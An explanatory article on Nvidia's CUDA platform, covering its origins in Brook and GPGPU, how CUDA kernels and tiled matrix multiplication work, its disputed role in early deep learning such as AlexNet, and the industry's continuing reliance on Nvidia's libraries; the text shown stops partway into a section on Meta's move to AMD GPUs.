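# CUDA: how Nvidia's GPU programming platform became the foundation of deep learning

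## What CUDA is and how it works

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for running general-purpose programs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many simple cores that do the same arithmetic on many data items at once. It consists of a small extension to the C and C++ programming languages, a compiler, software that runs the compiled program on the GPU, and libraries of mathematical routines. The name began as an acronym for Compute Unified Device Architecture. When Nvidia (2007) opened CUDA to the public, it advertised the platform for oil exploration, bioscience and financial modelling. CUDA is now best known for a later use, deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers.

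Neural networks suit these chips because most of their work is matrix multiplication. A layer of a network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of learned weights and passes each result through a simple function. When the layer handles a batch of examples together, it multiplies one matrix by another. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs produces about a million output numbers for a batch of 256 examples. Each output takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 8.6 billion FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). The simple function adds only a few operations per output. No output depends on any other output of the same layer, so a chip can work on thousands at the same time.

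### Computing by drawing

Before CUDA, a programmer who wanted a graphics card to do this arithmetic had to express it as a task of drawing a picture. This practice was called GPGPU, for general-purpose computing on GPUs, and a few groups even used it to run small neural networks. Its appeal was speed. In *A Toolkit for Computation on GPUs*, Buck and Purcell put the theoretical rate of a 3 GHz Pentium 4, an ordinary desktop processor (CPU) of the time, at about 6 billion multiplications a second. Nvidia's GeForce FX 5900 Ultra card reached over 20 billion, and its memory delivered data about four times as fast as the Pentium's.

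Harris, in *GPU Gems 2*, explained how to express a general calculation as graphics operations. An array of data becomes a texture, the kind of image that a game wraps around a 3D object. The body of a loop becomes a pixel shader, a short program that the card runs once per pixel to decide its colour. To start the calculation, the programmer draws a rectangle with one pixel for every result, and the colours of those pixels are the results. If the next step needs them, the card has to write them into another texture and the programmer draws again.

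This worked, but with severe restrictions. A shader could read from anywhere in a texture but write only to its own pixel, and only at the end. The chips had no integer type, so programs had to count with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are exact only for whole numbers up to 16,777,216. Worst for many algorithms, no copy of the shader could read what neighbouring copies had computed. In Buck and Purcell's examples, finding the largest value in a 1,024-by-1,024 image took ten successive drawings, each a quarter the size of the one before. Sorting the same number of values took 210 drawings, and they conceded that a CPU would often sort faster.

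### Brook, and what it could not express

Brook, a language from Stanford University, let programmers use a graphics card without dealing with texture memory or pixel shaders. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) describes its two main additions to C: the stream, a collection of data items that the card can process in parallel, and the kernel, a function that the card applies to every item. According to Stanford University's *Brook Language* documentation, the compiler placed streams in texture memory and turned kernels into pixel shaders. Brook also had reductions, operations such as a sum or a maximum that combine the items in a stream into fewer values.

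The Stanford group tested Brook on five applications: two standard linear algebra routines, image segmentation, the fast Fourier transform and ray tracing. The Brook programs ran about as fast as hand-written GPU code and up to seven times faster than the CPU versions, though that best case is a poor guide to a typical program's speedup. The comparison with hand-written code probably mattered more for what followed, because it meant that programmers could use a C-like language without losing much speed.

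But Brook ran on the same hardware and inherited its limits. Kernels had no access to global memory, the large memory on the card that every part of a program might want to share. Nickolls, Buck and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* that stream languages, such as Brook, also rule out dependencies among threads, the running copies of a kernel. If 256 threads all needed the same number, the programmer had no way to have one thread fetch it and hand it to the others. Fast matrix multiplication depends on this kind of sharing.

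### From Stanford to Nvidia

Ian Buck, Brook's lead author, took the work to Nvidia. The Next Platform dates the move to 2004, but Buck says in 3DTested's *Exclusive Interview* that he joined in 2005 to start the CUDA project with one other engineer. He also says he started CUDA while finishing his research at Stanford, so the two dates may describe different stages of the move. He shares the credit for CUDA with John Nickolls, Nvidia's director of architecture for GPU computing, who had earlier co-founded the parallel-computer company MasPar.

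Nvidia (2006) announced CUDA on 8 November 2006, at first for registered developers only. The public beta of the development kit followed on 16 February 2007, and version 1.0 later that year. Nvidia said processor cores could now "communicate, synchronise, and share data", a capability Brook lacked.

### The G80 chip

Sharing data between threads required new hardware, the GeForce 8800 and its G80 chip, which arrived with the announcement. Nvidia aimed the cards first at "hardcore gamers" and priced them at $599 or $449, the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006).

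Earlier Nvidia chips had two kinds of processor. Vertex processors worked out where the corners of triangles fall on the screen, and pixel processors coloured the triangles in. *NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008) explains why Nvidia merged them. Chips typically had about three pixel processors to every vertex processor, but no fixed ratio suits every scene. Large triangles leave the vertex processors mostly idle, and small triangles leave the pixel processors mostly idle. A chip with one kind of processor can divide its capacity between the two jobs as each scene requires. A processor general enough for both jobs also needs few further changes to run ordinary programs. Nvidia's engineers made those changes deliberately, adding instructions that read and write memory at any address and designing the computing features together with the CUDA language and compiler.

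The resulting chip had 128 identical cores in 16 groups of eight. Each group, called a multiprocessor, had 16 KB of fast on-chip shared memory and could keep 768 threads in progress at once, for a total of 12,288 across the chip.

The fastest version of the chip, the 8800 Ultra, had a peak speed of 576 GFLOP/s (billion FLOP per second). Its cores ran at 1.5 GHz, or 1.5 billion cycles a second. Each core could do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the eight cores in a multiprocessor could do 16 FLOP per cycle. Each multiprocessor also had two units for functions such as sines and square roots, which together contained eight more multipliers. That brought each multiprocessor to 24 FLOP per cycle, or 36 GFLOP/s at 1.5 GHz, and the chip had sixteen of them.

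Matrix multiplication cannot reach that figure even in principle, because it pairs every multiplication with an addition and so cannot use the spare multipliers. Its ceiling is 16 FLOP per cycle times 1.5 GHz times 16 multiprocessors, or 384 GFLOP/s. Any report of a program's utilization, the share of peak speed that it achieves, therefore needs to specify which peak it uses.

### A CUDA program step by step

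A CUDA program starts as an ordinary program on the CPU and calls the GPU for the parallel parts. Nickolls and colleagues introduce it with one of Brook's test cases, the routine that computes y = ax + y for two long lists of numbers, x and y, and a single number a. For a million elements, the GPU part and the line that starts it look like this:

```
__global__ void saxpy(int n, float a, float *x, float *y)
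{
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n)
        y[i] = a * x[i] + y[i];
}

saxpy<<<3907, 256>>>(1000000, 2.0f, x, y);
```

The card has its own memory, so the program first reserves space there and copies x and y into it. The last line above then launches 3,907 thread blocks of 256 threads each, as set by the numbers in the triple brackets. A thread block is a group of threads that run on one multiprocessor, share its fast memory and can wait for one another. All the blocks of one launch form a grid.

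Every thread runs the same few lines, and threads differ only in their position. Thread 5 of block 10 computes 10 × 256 + 5, so it works on element 2,565. A CPU program would need a loop to do this work, but here each iteration runs as a separate thread.

The grid has 3,907 blocks because a million divided by 256 is 3,906.25, and the programmer has to round up. The last block has only 64 elements to process, and the line beginning with "if" keeps its other 192 threads from writing past the end of the list. Three blocks of 256 threads fill a multiprocessor's 768 places, so an 8800 runs 48 blocks at a time, and the hardware starts a new one whenever an old one finishes. When the whole grid is done, the program copies y back to the CPU's memory. For small problems, the copying can take more time than the calculation saves.

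The threads in this example work independently, but threads adding up a list have to share their results. Each thread of a block first copies one number into shared memory. Then 128 threads each add a pair of numbers, 64 threads add pairs of the results, and after eight rounds a single thread holds the total for the block. Between rounds, every thread calls a barrier, `__syncthreads()`, which makes it wait until all the threads of the block have reached the barrier and their writes are visible. Without the barrier, a thread could read a number before another thread had written it.

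Blocks have no such barrier between them, so the program launches a second kernel to combine the block totals. The GPU finishes the first grid before it starts the second. Three launches reduce the 1,048,576 values of Buck and Purcell's image to 4,096 partial results, then 16, then one, whereas their graphics version took ten drawings. Most of the traffic also stays in shared memory, while the graphics version wrote every intermediate result to a texture and read it back.

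### Why old programs run on new chips

The ban on waiting between blocks is inconvenient for some algorithms, but it lets the hardware schedule blocks freely. Because no block depends on another, a chip can run them in any order, one after another on a single multiprocessor or all at once on hundreds, and produce the same result. The programmer never states how many multiprocessors there are, and a larger chip finishes the same set of blocks faster. The current edition of Nvidia's *Programming Model* guide keeps the rule, with some exceptions.

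Instructions also change between generations of chips, and dividing a program into independent blocks doesn't solve that problem. Nvidia handles it with PTX, an intermediate code between C and machine code. The compiler produces PTX, and a second translation step turns it into the instructions of a particular GPU. Lindholm and colleagues describe PTX as a stable target that provides compatibility over several generations of chips, even as the chips' own instructions change. A developer who ships a program with its PTX can therefore expect it to run on cards released later.

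CUDA keeps old programs from breaking on new chips, but it does much less to keep them fast. A kernel sized for 16 KB of shared memory will leave much of a later chip's larger shared memory idle, and a programmer has to retune it to get the speed the new chip offers.

### Warps and the cost of branching

The multiprocessor groups its threads into warps of 32 and issues one instruction to a whole warp at a time. On the G80, the multiprocessor's eight cores carry out that instruction over four cycles. This lets 32 threads share one set of control circuitry. It also helps with slow memory, because a read from global memory can take hundreds of cycles, and in the meantime the multiprocessor switches without delay to another of its 24 warps. A programmer can write correct code without knowing about warps, but they affect how fast it runs.

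A warp slows down when its threads take different paths through a program. Suppose a kernel contains an if-else with 20 instructions on each side, and the even-numbered threads take one side while the odd-numbered threads take the other. The warp has to go through all 40 instructions, with half its threads switched off on each side, so this part of the program runs at half speed. If all the threads of one warp take the first side and all the threads of another warp take the second, there is no slowdown. Programs full of unpredictable decisions are therefore a poor fit for a GPU, but matrix multiplication involves almost none.

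### Matrix multiplication and tiles

A simple kernel for matrix multiplication reads so much data from memory that it leaves most of the chip's computing power unused. Each thread computes one element of the result by going along a row of the first matrix and down a column of the second. At every step it reads two 4-byte numbers from global memory, then does one multiplication and one addition. That is 8 bytes for 2 FLOP, or 4 bytes per FLOP. The 8800 Ultra's memory delivered 104 GB/s, so the kernel cannot exceed 26 GFLOP/s, however many cores the chip has.

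Kirk and Hwu (2009) did the same calculation in *CUDA Memories*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, for a slower version of the card with 86.4 GB/s of memory bandwidth. That bandwidth limited the code to 21.6 GFLOP/s. The code ran at about 15 GFLOP/s, compared with the card's multiply-add peak of about 346 GFLOP/s.

The way out is to notice that the threads keep fetching the same numbers. In the product of two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, every input number takes part in 1,024 different results, and the simple kernel fetches it 1,024 times. (The y = ax + y routine offers no such opening. It uses each number once, so memory limits it to about 17 GFLOP/s on the Ultra whatever the programmer does.) With shared memory, a block can fetch a number once and use it many times. Kirk and Hwu's version gives each block of 256 threads a 16-by-16 square of the result, called a tile, and works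 in phases:

1. Each thread copies one number from the first matrix and one from the second into shared memory, so that the block now holds a 16-by-16 tile of each.
2. The threads wait at a barrier until both tiles are complete.
3. Each thread does 16 multiplications and 16 additions with numbers from the tiles, and adds the result to its running total.
4. The threads wait again, so that none of them overwrites a tile that another is still reading, and the block moves on to the next pair of tiles.

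In each phase, the block reads 512 numbers (2,048 bytes) from global memory and does 256 × 32 = 8,192 FLOP. That is 4 FLOP per byte, compared with 0.25 for the simple kernel. The same 100 GB/s now supports 400 GFLOP/s, slightly more than the 384 GFLOP/s that the Ultra's cores could deliver on this task, so memory is no longer the bottleneck.

Brook could not express this kind of cooperation, which raises the limit that memory places on speed by a factor of 16. The gain in actual speed was smaller. Kirk and Hwu's chart of measured results only goes up to 100 GFLOP/s, even for the best tiled kernels. The GPU also has to execute instructions for counting loop steps, computing addresses and reading shared memory, which leaves less time for arithmetic. Larger tiles would cut memory traffic further, but a 32-by-32 tile with one thread per element needs 1,024 threads, and a block could have at most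 512 at the time.

Getting past such obstacles takes specialist knowledge, and the right choices change with each chip and matrix size. Few people who need a matrix product want to do this work themselves, so CUDA came with cuBLAS, a library of tuned functions for matrix multiplication and other standard linear algebra. Buck told The Next Platform that Nvidia started a library team at the same time as CUDA. cuBLAS still computes matrix products in tiles. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User Guide*, which covers the much later A100 chip, shows that tiles of 256 by 128 run most efficiently when they fit the matrix. When they fit badly, some blocks do most of their computation on elements outside the matrix, and cuBLAS would pick narrower tiles to reduce the waste. The library handles these choices for people training neural networks. Nvidia later took the same approach with cuDNN,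 for neural-network operations, and NCCL, for communication between GPUs.

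## Did CUDA make deep learning possible?

Between 2009 and 2013, a few research groups used CUDA to train neural networks far larger than most academics could have attempted before. People disagree about how much credit CUDA deserves.

Nvidia gives CUDA most of the credit for deep learning. In Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* (2026), Ian Buck attributes CUDA's success to changing the C language "as little as possible", and says the company was determined to put CUDA in every GPU. "It cost the company billions," he says, and made no money for ten years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the huge number of machines running CUDA attracted developers, whose work led to breakthroughs such as deep learning. Both men have a stake in this account, and the size of Nvidia's investment doesn't show that CUDA was necessary. But putting CUDA in every GPU did matter, because a student who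 bought a card for games could run CUDA on it. The main CUDA experiments described below all ran on GeForce gaming cards.

Another view is that cheap gaming chips, large datasets and better training methods made deep learning possible, and CUDA was a convenience. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) introduced AlexNet, the network that led computer vision researchers to adopt deep learning. In a prologue to a later reprint, they named two things deep networks had needed, neither of them specific to CUDA: "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

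Sara Hooker offered a third explanation in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. This is compatible with Nvidia's account, since CUDA could have been decisive even if neural networks were lucky to suit it.

The evidence suggests that CUDA sped up the development of deep learning, probably by a few years, and made it feasible for small groups. Without CUDA, researchers would probably have developed it later using other software.

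### What researchers did with CUDA

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, made an early and fairly careful measurement. They trained restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that learn patterns from unlabelled examples, on patches of natural images. Their GPU was a GTX 280 with 240 cores. For comparison they used the dual-core 3.16 GHz processor in the same PC, with the faster of two highly tuned linear algebra libraries. These are the times for a million examples:

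| Weights in the network | Dual-core CPU | GTX 280 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8.3 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

Researchers stack such machines to build deep belief networks. The published networks that Raina and colleagues looked up had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, but they wanted to train networks with 100 million parameters on tens of millions of examples. Training the 45-million-weight network on ten million examples would take two weeks on the CPU and about five hours on the GPU.

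The 70-fold speedup is partly due to the CPU slowing down on the largest network, which has 10.8 times as many weights as the 4.2-million-weight one. The GPU took 9.4 times as long on it, roughly as one would expect, but the CPU took 42 times as long, which explains most of the jump in the speedup from 16 to 73. Had the CPU kept its earlier pace per weight, it would have finished the largest network in about nine hours, and the GPU would have been 19 times faster, which is still a large advantage.

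A group at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, then used this speed to beat more elaborate methods with a simple one. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained plain networks with backpropagation, a decades-old algorithm that adjusts each weight according to its contribution to the error. Their best network had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours on a GTX 280. It misclassified 35 of the 10,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, compared with 39 for the best earlier method. The margin was small, but the networks had not needed the special preparation that many researchers had believed deep networks required before backpropagation would work on them at all.

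The GPU did the main calculations 40 times faster than the CPU, which implies that the same run would have taken about six months on the CPU. The paper doesn't specify how many of the processor's four cores the comparison used. Even with CPU code four times faster, the run would have taken almost seven weeks.

The group next built convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) found that the GPU was 10 times as fast as the CPU for small networks and 60 times as fast for huge ones. On NORB, a set of images of 3D objects, one pass through the data took 35 minutes on a GPU and over 35 hours on a CPU. They trained their best NORB design 100 times from different random starting weights to see how much the result varied. At about five passes per run, this would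 take one GPU 12 days and the CPU two years.

They found optimising CUDA code by hand "very time-consuming and error prone", so they mostly skipped shared memory and relied on the cache that Nvidia had added to its newer cards. Simply moving the program from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480 made it run two to three times faster. That gain came from better chips, although CUDA let the same program run on both cards.

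AlexNet came next. Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Alex Krizhevsky, then a graduate student in Toronto, had already written cuda-convnet, a CUDA program for convolutional networks. He extended it to use several GPUs and trained AlexNet on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. The network had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. The network was too big for one card's 3 GB of memory, so Krizhevsky put half on each and had the cards read each other's memory directly.

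In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the Toronto entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single one, with an error of about 18%, would also have won easily.

Hsu writes that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. At six days per run, he could fit about 60 consecutive runs into a year, compared with six on hardware ten times slower.

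### Neural networks on graphics cards before CUDA

CUDA wasn't strictly necessary, because researchers had already been running neural networks on graphics cards for years. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used pixel shaders on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro to find text in images about 20 times faster than on a CPU. But their network had only 30 units in each hidden layer, and they used the card only to run the network after training. Training is harder because the program has to pass errors backwards and update every weight.

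Ian Buck worked on training neural networks on GPUs before CUDA existed. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2005 paper by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, describes training a two-layer network on MNIST digits with about twenty shaders. With 1,000 hidden units, an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained the network 3.3 times faster than a basic program on a Pentium 4. However, Intel's tuned maths library made the same Pentium 2.2 times faster, so the card was only 1.5 times faster than good CPU code. With 200 hidden units, the CPU was faster. An ATI card reached a speedup of 7.0, but its error rate was about twice as high because its 24-bit numbers were too coarse for the tiny weight updates made during training.

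A year later, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) reported similar results for convolutional networks. Pixel shaders gave a speedup of 3.1 to 4.1 times and better CPU code gave 2.4 to 3.0 times, so the graphics card was hardly faster by enough to justify the difficulty of programming it.

GPUs trained networks about 1.5 times as fast as tuned CPU code in 2005, and 9 to 73 times as fast in Raina and colleagues' 2009 tests. The lowest figures in those tests came from networks in which each unit took input from only a small patch of the image. Faster chips explain part of the change. By Buck and Purcell's figures, a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra could do a little over three times as many multiplications per second as a Pentium 4. The GTX 280's cores, at 1.3 GHz, could do 311 billion per second, about twelve times the peak of the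 dual-core processor in the 2009 tests. So the gap in raw speed grew less than fourfold, while the gap in training speed grew at least sixfold. The arithmetic is rough, and the networks and cards differed, but the comparison suggests that programs had also got better at using the GPU.

Steinkraus and colleagues write that they were held back because copies of a shader could not communicate. They also had to guess at the best memory layout, because neither Nvidia nor ATI had published how its cache worked. CUDA dealt with much of this by giving programmers shared memory, barriers and a tuned matrix library. Shared memory is hardware, so it could be credited to the chips instead of CUDA, but Nvidia designed chip and language together, and the line between them is partly a matter of definition.

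### Other ways to program a graphics card

Nvidia's main rival, ATI, had the same idea and announced its Stream Computing initiative on 29 September 2006, almost six weeks before CUDA. Newton (2007), in *2007: ATI, NVIDIA Reach for High Performance Computing Status*, compared the two a few months later. ATI reported a 16-fold speedup for a financial risk simulation and a 20-fold one for seismic research, but it was announcing a direction for the company rather than a product, while Nvidia had a C compiler. Newton expected the compiler to make Nvidia's approach more accessible to the software industry and judged that Nvidia was in the lead.

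AMD, which had bought ATI, later shipped Brook+, a version of Buck's Stanford language, so it started from a design in which threads could not cooperate. The first specification of OpenCL, an open standard for programming chips from many makers, came out in December 2008, when CUDA had been in public use for almost two years.

AMD's weakness doesn't seem to have been its hardware. The blogger mrb (2010) rated AMD's GPUs above Nvidia's for general-purpose computing. That is one enthusiast's opinion, but if it is roughly right, researchers chose Nvidia despite having a fast alternative, which supports Buck's emphasis on the programming language.

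OpenCL appeared almost four years before AlexNet won its contest, which counts against the stronger claim that deep learning needed CUDA. Without CUDA, some of the effort that went into CUDA programs would have gone into OpenCL or Brook+, and a programmer as skilled as Krizhevsky might well have made one of them work. But CUDA had already shown what such a platform should look like, and OpenCL's designers might have taken longer without that example.

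### Would CPUs have been enough?

Intel researchers argued in 2010 that the famous GPU speedups came largely from comparing tuned GPU programs with poor CPU ones. They optimised 14 computing tasks for both a GTX 280 and Intel's Core i7 960. The GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average, though over 14 times faster in some cases, according to Computerworld's *battle lines drawn over parallel processing*. Nvidia replied that Intel had not published its code, and cited ten customers who reported speedups of 100 times or more. bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* called the result embarrassing for Intel, which had set out to debunk GPUs but found them faster. mrb pointed out that Intel had also compared a recent processor with a two-year-old graphics card.

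Intel was right about the baselines, at least for the largest claimed speedups. The Core i7 960 had four cores at 3.2 GHz, and each could do four multiplications per cycle, or 51 billion a second in total. The GTX 280's peak was about six times higher. A program limited by arithmetic, as neural-network training mostly is, should not gain much more than that if both versions are equally well tuned. A 60- or 70-fold speedup has to come partly from comparison with a slow CPU program or an older CPU.

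But a factor of five matters a great deal when the job takes a week. If each of Krizhevsky's two cards did the work of five well-programmed processors, AlexNet would have needed almost two months on one desktop CPU. The real factor may have been larger. *Motorcycle Classification in Urban Scenarios using Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (2018) reports a later benchmark in which an Nvidia Tesla K40 trained a standard ImageNet network over ten times faster than an Intel Ivy Bridge processor. At that rate AlexNet would have taken close to four months, so a student could have trained it once but could not have spent a year training it repeatedly.

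The obvious alternative to GPUs was to use many CPUs, as Google did in 2012. Its researchers trained a network with over a billion parameters in a few days on 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines. The network learned from unlabelled images, and some of its units came to respond to faces. So an organisation with a thousand available machines could train very large networks on CPUs.

*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) reproduced some of these results on three servers with four GTX 680 cards each. Andrew Ng took part in both projects, and a co-author of the 2013 paper worked at Nvidia. The three-server network had 1.8 billion parameters, and its best face-detecting unit distinguished faces from other images with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing. Sixteen servers could train a network of 11 billion parameters in about three days, although its units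 recognised faces and cats slightly less well than the smaller network's.

The chips can't account for all of this result, though people often cite it as a triumph of GPUs over CPUs. Twelve GPUs replaced 16,000 CPU cores, or about 1,300 cores per GPU, a far larger ratio than any comparison of single chips shows. Much of the difference probably came from communication. Coates and colleagues calculated that sending 250 million parameters between machines over ordinary Ethernet takes at least eight seconds, while a GPU needs only milliseconds per image to compute how to adjust them. They used InfiniBand, a much faster type of network, and needed far fewer machines. The GPUs helped mainly by fitting enough computing power into a few machines to avoid most of the communication.

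### What ImageNet contributed

Cireşan and colleagues were training deep convolutional networks with CUDA on gaming cards a year before AlexNet's victory. In 2011 their network won four image recognition contests, Hsu writes, but on smaller datasets, and the results did not change the field of computer vision. The much larger ImageNet dataset made the difference. Fei-Fei Li started the project in 2006 and completed it in 2009, with online workers labelling the pictures. It grew to over 15 million images in about 22,000 categories, while most earlier labelled datasets held tens of thousands.

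ImageNet was not enough by itself either. Li's contest began in 2010, and for two years the best programs made only marginal progress. Hsu concludes that neural networks, big datasets and GPU computing each needed the others. That fits the sequence of events, although the 2011 contests show that the IDSIA networks already worked well. They had not yet been given a test hard enough to impress sceptics, so part of ImageNet's contribution was to persuade people.

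The other part was technical. A network with 60 million parameters can memorise a small training set, a problem known as overfitting. Even with 1.2 million images, Krizhevsky and colleagues had to take steps to reduce overfitting. They trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step.

They also replaced each unit's usual smooth response curve with a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Networks with these units, called ReLUs, trained several times faster. The researchers wrote that they could not otherwise have experimented with such large networks. This small change in formula saved about as much time as moving from a well-programmed CPU to a GPU did in Intel's tests. It is probably the best single piece of evidence that training methods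 deserve a large share of the credit.

### Did the hardware choose the idea?

The early GPU work gives Hooker's argument some direct support. Steinkraus and colleagues considered several machine-learning methods for their graphics card. They rejected support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour search because these access memory too often, and kept neural networks because they suited the chip. Support vector machines were a leading method at the time, and their supporters had no reason to expect that hardware built for video games would determine which method prevailed.

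GPUs also influenced the design of neural networks. Coates and colleagues' first CUDA code ran at 300 GFLOP/s on cards capable of over 1,000. They then changed the network so that whole groups of units took input from the same patch of the image. This turned the calculation into ordinary matrix multiplication and raised the speed of the main operations to between 700 and 885 GFLOP/s.

Yet GPUs only narrowed the range of practical methods, and those that suited the hardware still had to produce good results on hard problems. Raina and colleagues mention that by 2008 another group had already put support vector machines on GPUs. They themselves redesigned sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a combination of a few learned building blocks, and made it 5 to 15 times faster. They sped up some of their deep belief networks far more. But AlexNet, the network that changed computer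 vision, learned from labelled images and used neither sparse coding nor deep belief networks.

Luck still played a part, since neural networks benefited from a platform that Nvidia had first aimed at other customers.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The Computer History Museum released AlexNet's original source code in 2025, so programmers could now test how much the network depended on CUDA. They could rewrite it in OpenCL and train it on an AMD card from 2012. If training took about a week, it would show that similar speed was possible without CUDA. If it took months even after careful tuning, Nvidia's account would look much stronger. Running a pixel shader version on a GTX 580, the same card AlexNet used, would separate CUDA's effect from the chip's. Timing a tuned version on a 2012 CPU would settle the argument about CPU baselines, at least for this network.

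None of these tests would measure how hard the programs were to write, which is the main basis of Buck's case. Historians would need to find out how long Krizhevsky worked on cuda-convnet, and how many groups tried shaders or AMD's tools and gave up. If a group had trained a network of AlexNet's size on an AMD card before 2012, that would be good evidence that CUDA was only a convenience.

Hooker's claim is harder to test because the methods that lost have received far less work since. Someone would have to give one of them suitable hardware and years of tuning, and see whether it caught up.

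## Does deep learning still depend on CUDA?

Krizhevsky wrote his own CUDA code to train AlexNet, but most people who train neural networks today never write a kernel. They describe the network in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls libraries that run the computations on the GPU. The better these frameworks and libraries work on other chips, the less the people using them depend on CUDA.

The largest AI companies can already train and run models without CUDA. Most other users could too, but they would lose speed or spend more engineering time. These drawbacks are shrinking, and they seem to be shrinking faster for inference (running a trained model to produce outputs) than for training.

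### How frameworks came to rely on Nvidia's libraries

By 2014, the frameworks Caffe, Torch7 and Theano each had their own GPU kernels, which their developers had to retune for each generation of chips. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) presented Nvidia's solution, a library of tuned neural-network routines that any framework could call.

The hardest routine to write was convolution, which slides filters across an image, but a matrix product can compute the same result. Each filter becomes a row of one matrix. For every position of the filter, the program copies the image patch beneath it into a column of a second matrix. The product of the two contains every filter's response at every position, and GPUs already multiplied matrices very efficiently.

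But neighbouring patches overlap, so the second matrix contains the same numbers many times over. One layer in the paper's tests slides 9-by-9 filters over 128 images, each 64 by 64 with 96 numbers at every point. Each patch has 9 × 9 × 96 = 7,776 numbers, and there are 56 × 56 patches in each image, or 401,408 in the batch. At 4 bytes per number, the matrix would take about 12.5 GB, nearly all the memory of the Tesla K40 card in the tests, compared with about 0.2 GB for the input.

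cuDNN never stores the full matrix. GPUs multiply matrices one tile at a time, so the kernel works out which input numbers belong in the next tile and fetches only those into on-chip memory. This takes some extra arithmetic to find the right addresses, but no extra space on the card.

With cuDNN, Caffe trained a standard network 36% faster, a modest gain that cut training time by about 26%. Probably more important for the frameworks, the library reached 23–35% of peak speed on the K40 and 30–51% on the newer GTX 980 without any retuning by its users. Nvidia had taken over the job of keeping old programs fast on new chips. Chetlur and colleagues noted that others could implement the same routines for other platforms, but someone would have to write and maintain them.

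Training on several GPUs added a second dependence. Typically each GPU has a copy of the network and works on different examples. After every step, the GPUs have to add up their gradients, the adjustments each copy has calculated for the weights. Nvidia's NCCL library can do this operation, called an all-reduce, by passing data around a ring.

With eight GPUs, each one divides its gradients into eight pieces. In every round, each GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on in the next round. After seven rounds, each GPU has the complete sum for one piece. The GPUs then pass these sums along for seven more rounds, until each GPU has all eight.

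Each of N GPUs sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of the gradients. With eight GPUs and 1 GB of gradients, each GPU sends 1.75 GB, which takes 35 milliseconds at 50 GB/s, compared with many seconds over the ordinary Ethernet that Coates and colleagues avoided. Adding GPUs never raises the amount each one sends above twice the size of the gradients, but it does add rounds of communication, which increase the delay.

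### Why leaving is costly

*CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Nvidia counts more than 11 million CUDA developers and over 1,000 libraries. The developer count covers every field from film effects to drug discovery, so it is weak evidence about deep learning in particular. The libraries matter more because Nvidia keeps them tuned, and a company that leaves CUDA has to find a replacement for each one it uses.

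Wheatley (2026) writes in *With $23M in funding, Luminal is the latest startup* that developers have to rewrite much of the underlying code to run their models on other chips. This applies more to hand-written CUDA kernels than to models that use only PyTorch's standard operations, because PyTorch's contributors have already done much of the porting to AMD.

Ian Buck told Computer Weekly that 400 Nvidia engineers spent four months improving the software that runs one model, DeepSeek-R1, on the company's GB200 system, and made it four times faster on the same hardware. That is over 130 years of engineering time, though Buck says 95% of the improvements apply to other models too. Part of the gain came from switching to four-bit numbers, but a rival chip with the same peak speed could still be several times slower in practice without similar work.

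The 2024 version of Nvidia's CUDA licence forbade users to reverse-engineer the output of CUDA's tools to translate it for other companies' chips. This restriction seems aimed at software that runs compiled CUDA programs on rival hardware. It doesn't appear to cover a company that translates its own source code, which is the more common way for AI companies to move to other chips.

France's competition authority listed the industry's dependence on CUDA among its concerns in a June 2024 opinion on generative AI. The opinion described a risk but did not find that Nvidia had broken the law. A full investigation could reveal more about why customers stayed, because an authority can demand internal documents.

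### Training on other chips

Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models describes training them on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which don't run CUDA. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips alongside Nvidia's GPUs. So leading AI models can be trained without CUDA, but few companies could design their own chips and write a compiler for them, as Google did.

Meta's experience is more useful here because Meta bought GPUs from AMD, a rival of Nvidia, and moved existing programs to them. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) describes how engineers at Meta and AMD adapted the training of recommendation models, which choose posts and advertisements, to AMD's MI350X GPU. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, includes HIP, a C++ dialect that closely resembles CUDA, and tools that translate CUDA source code into HIP.

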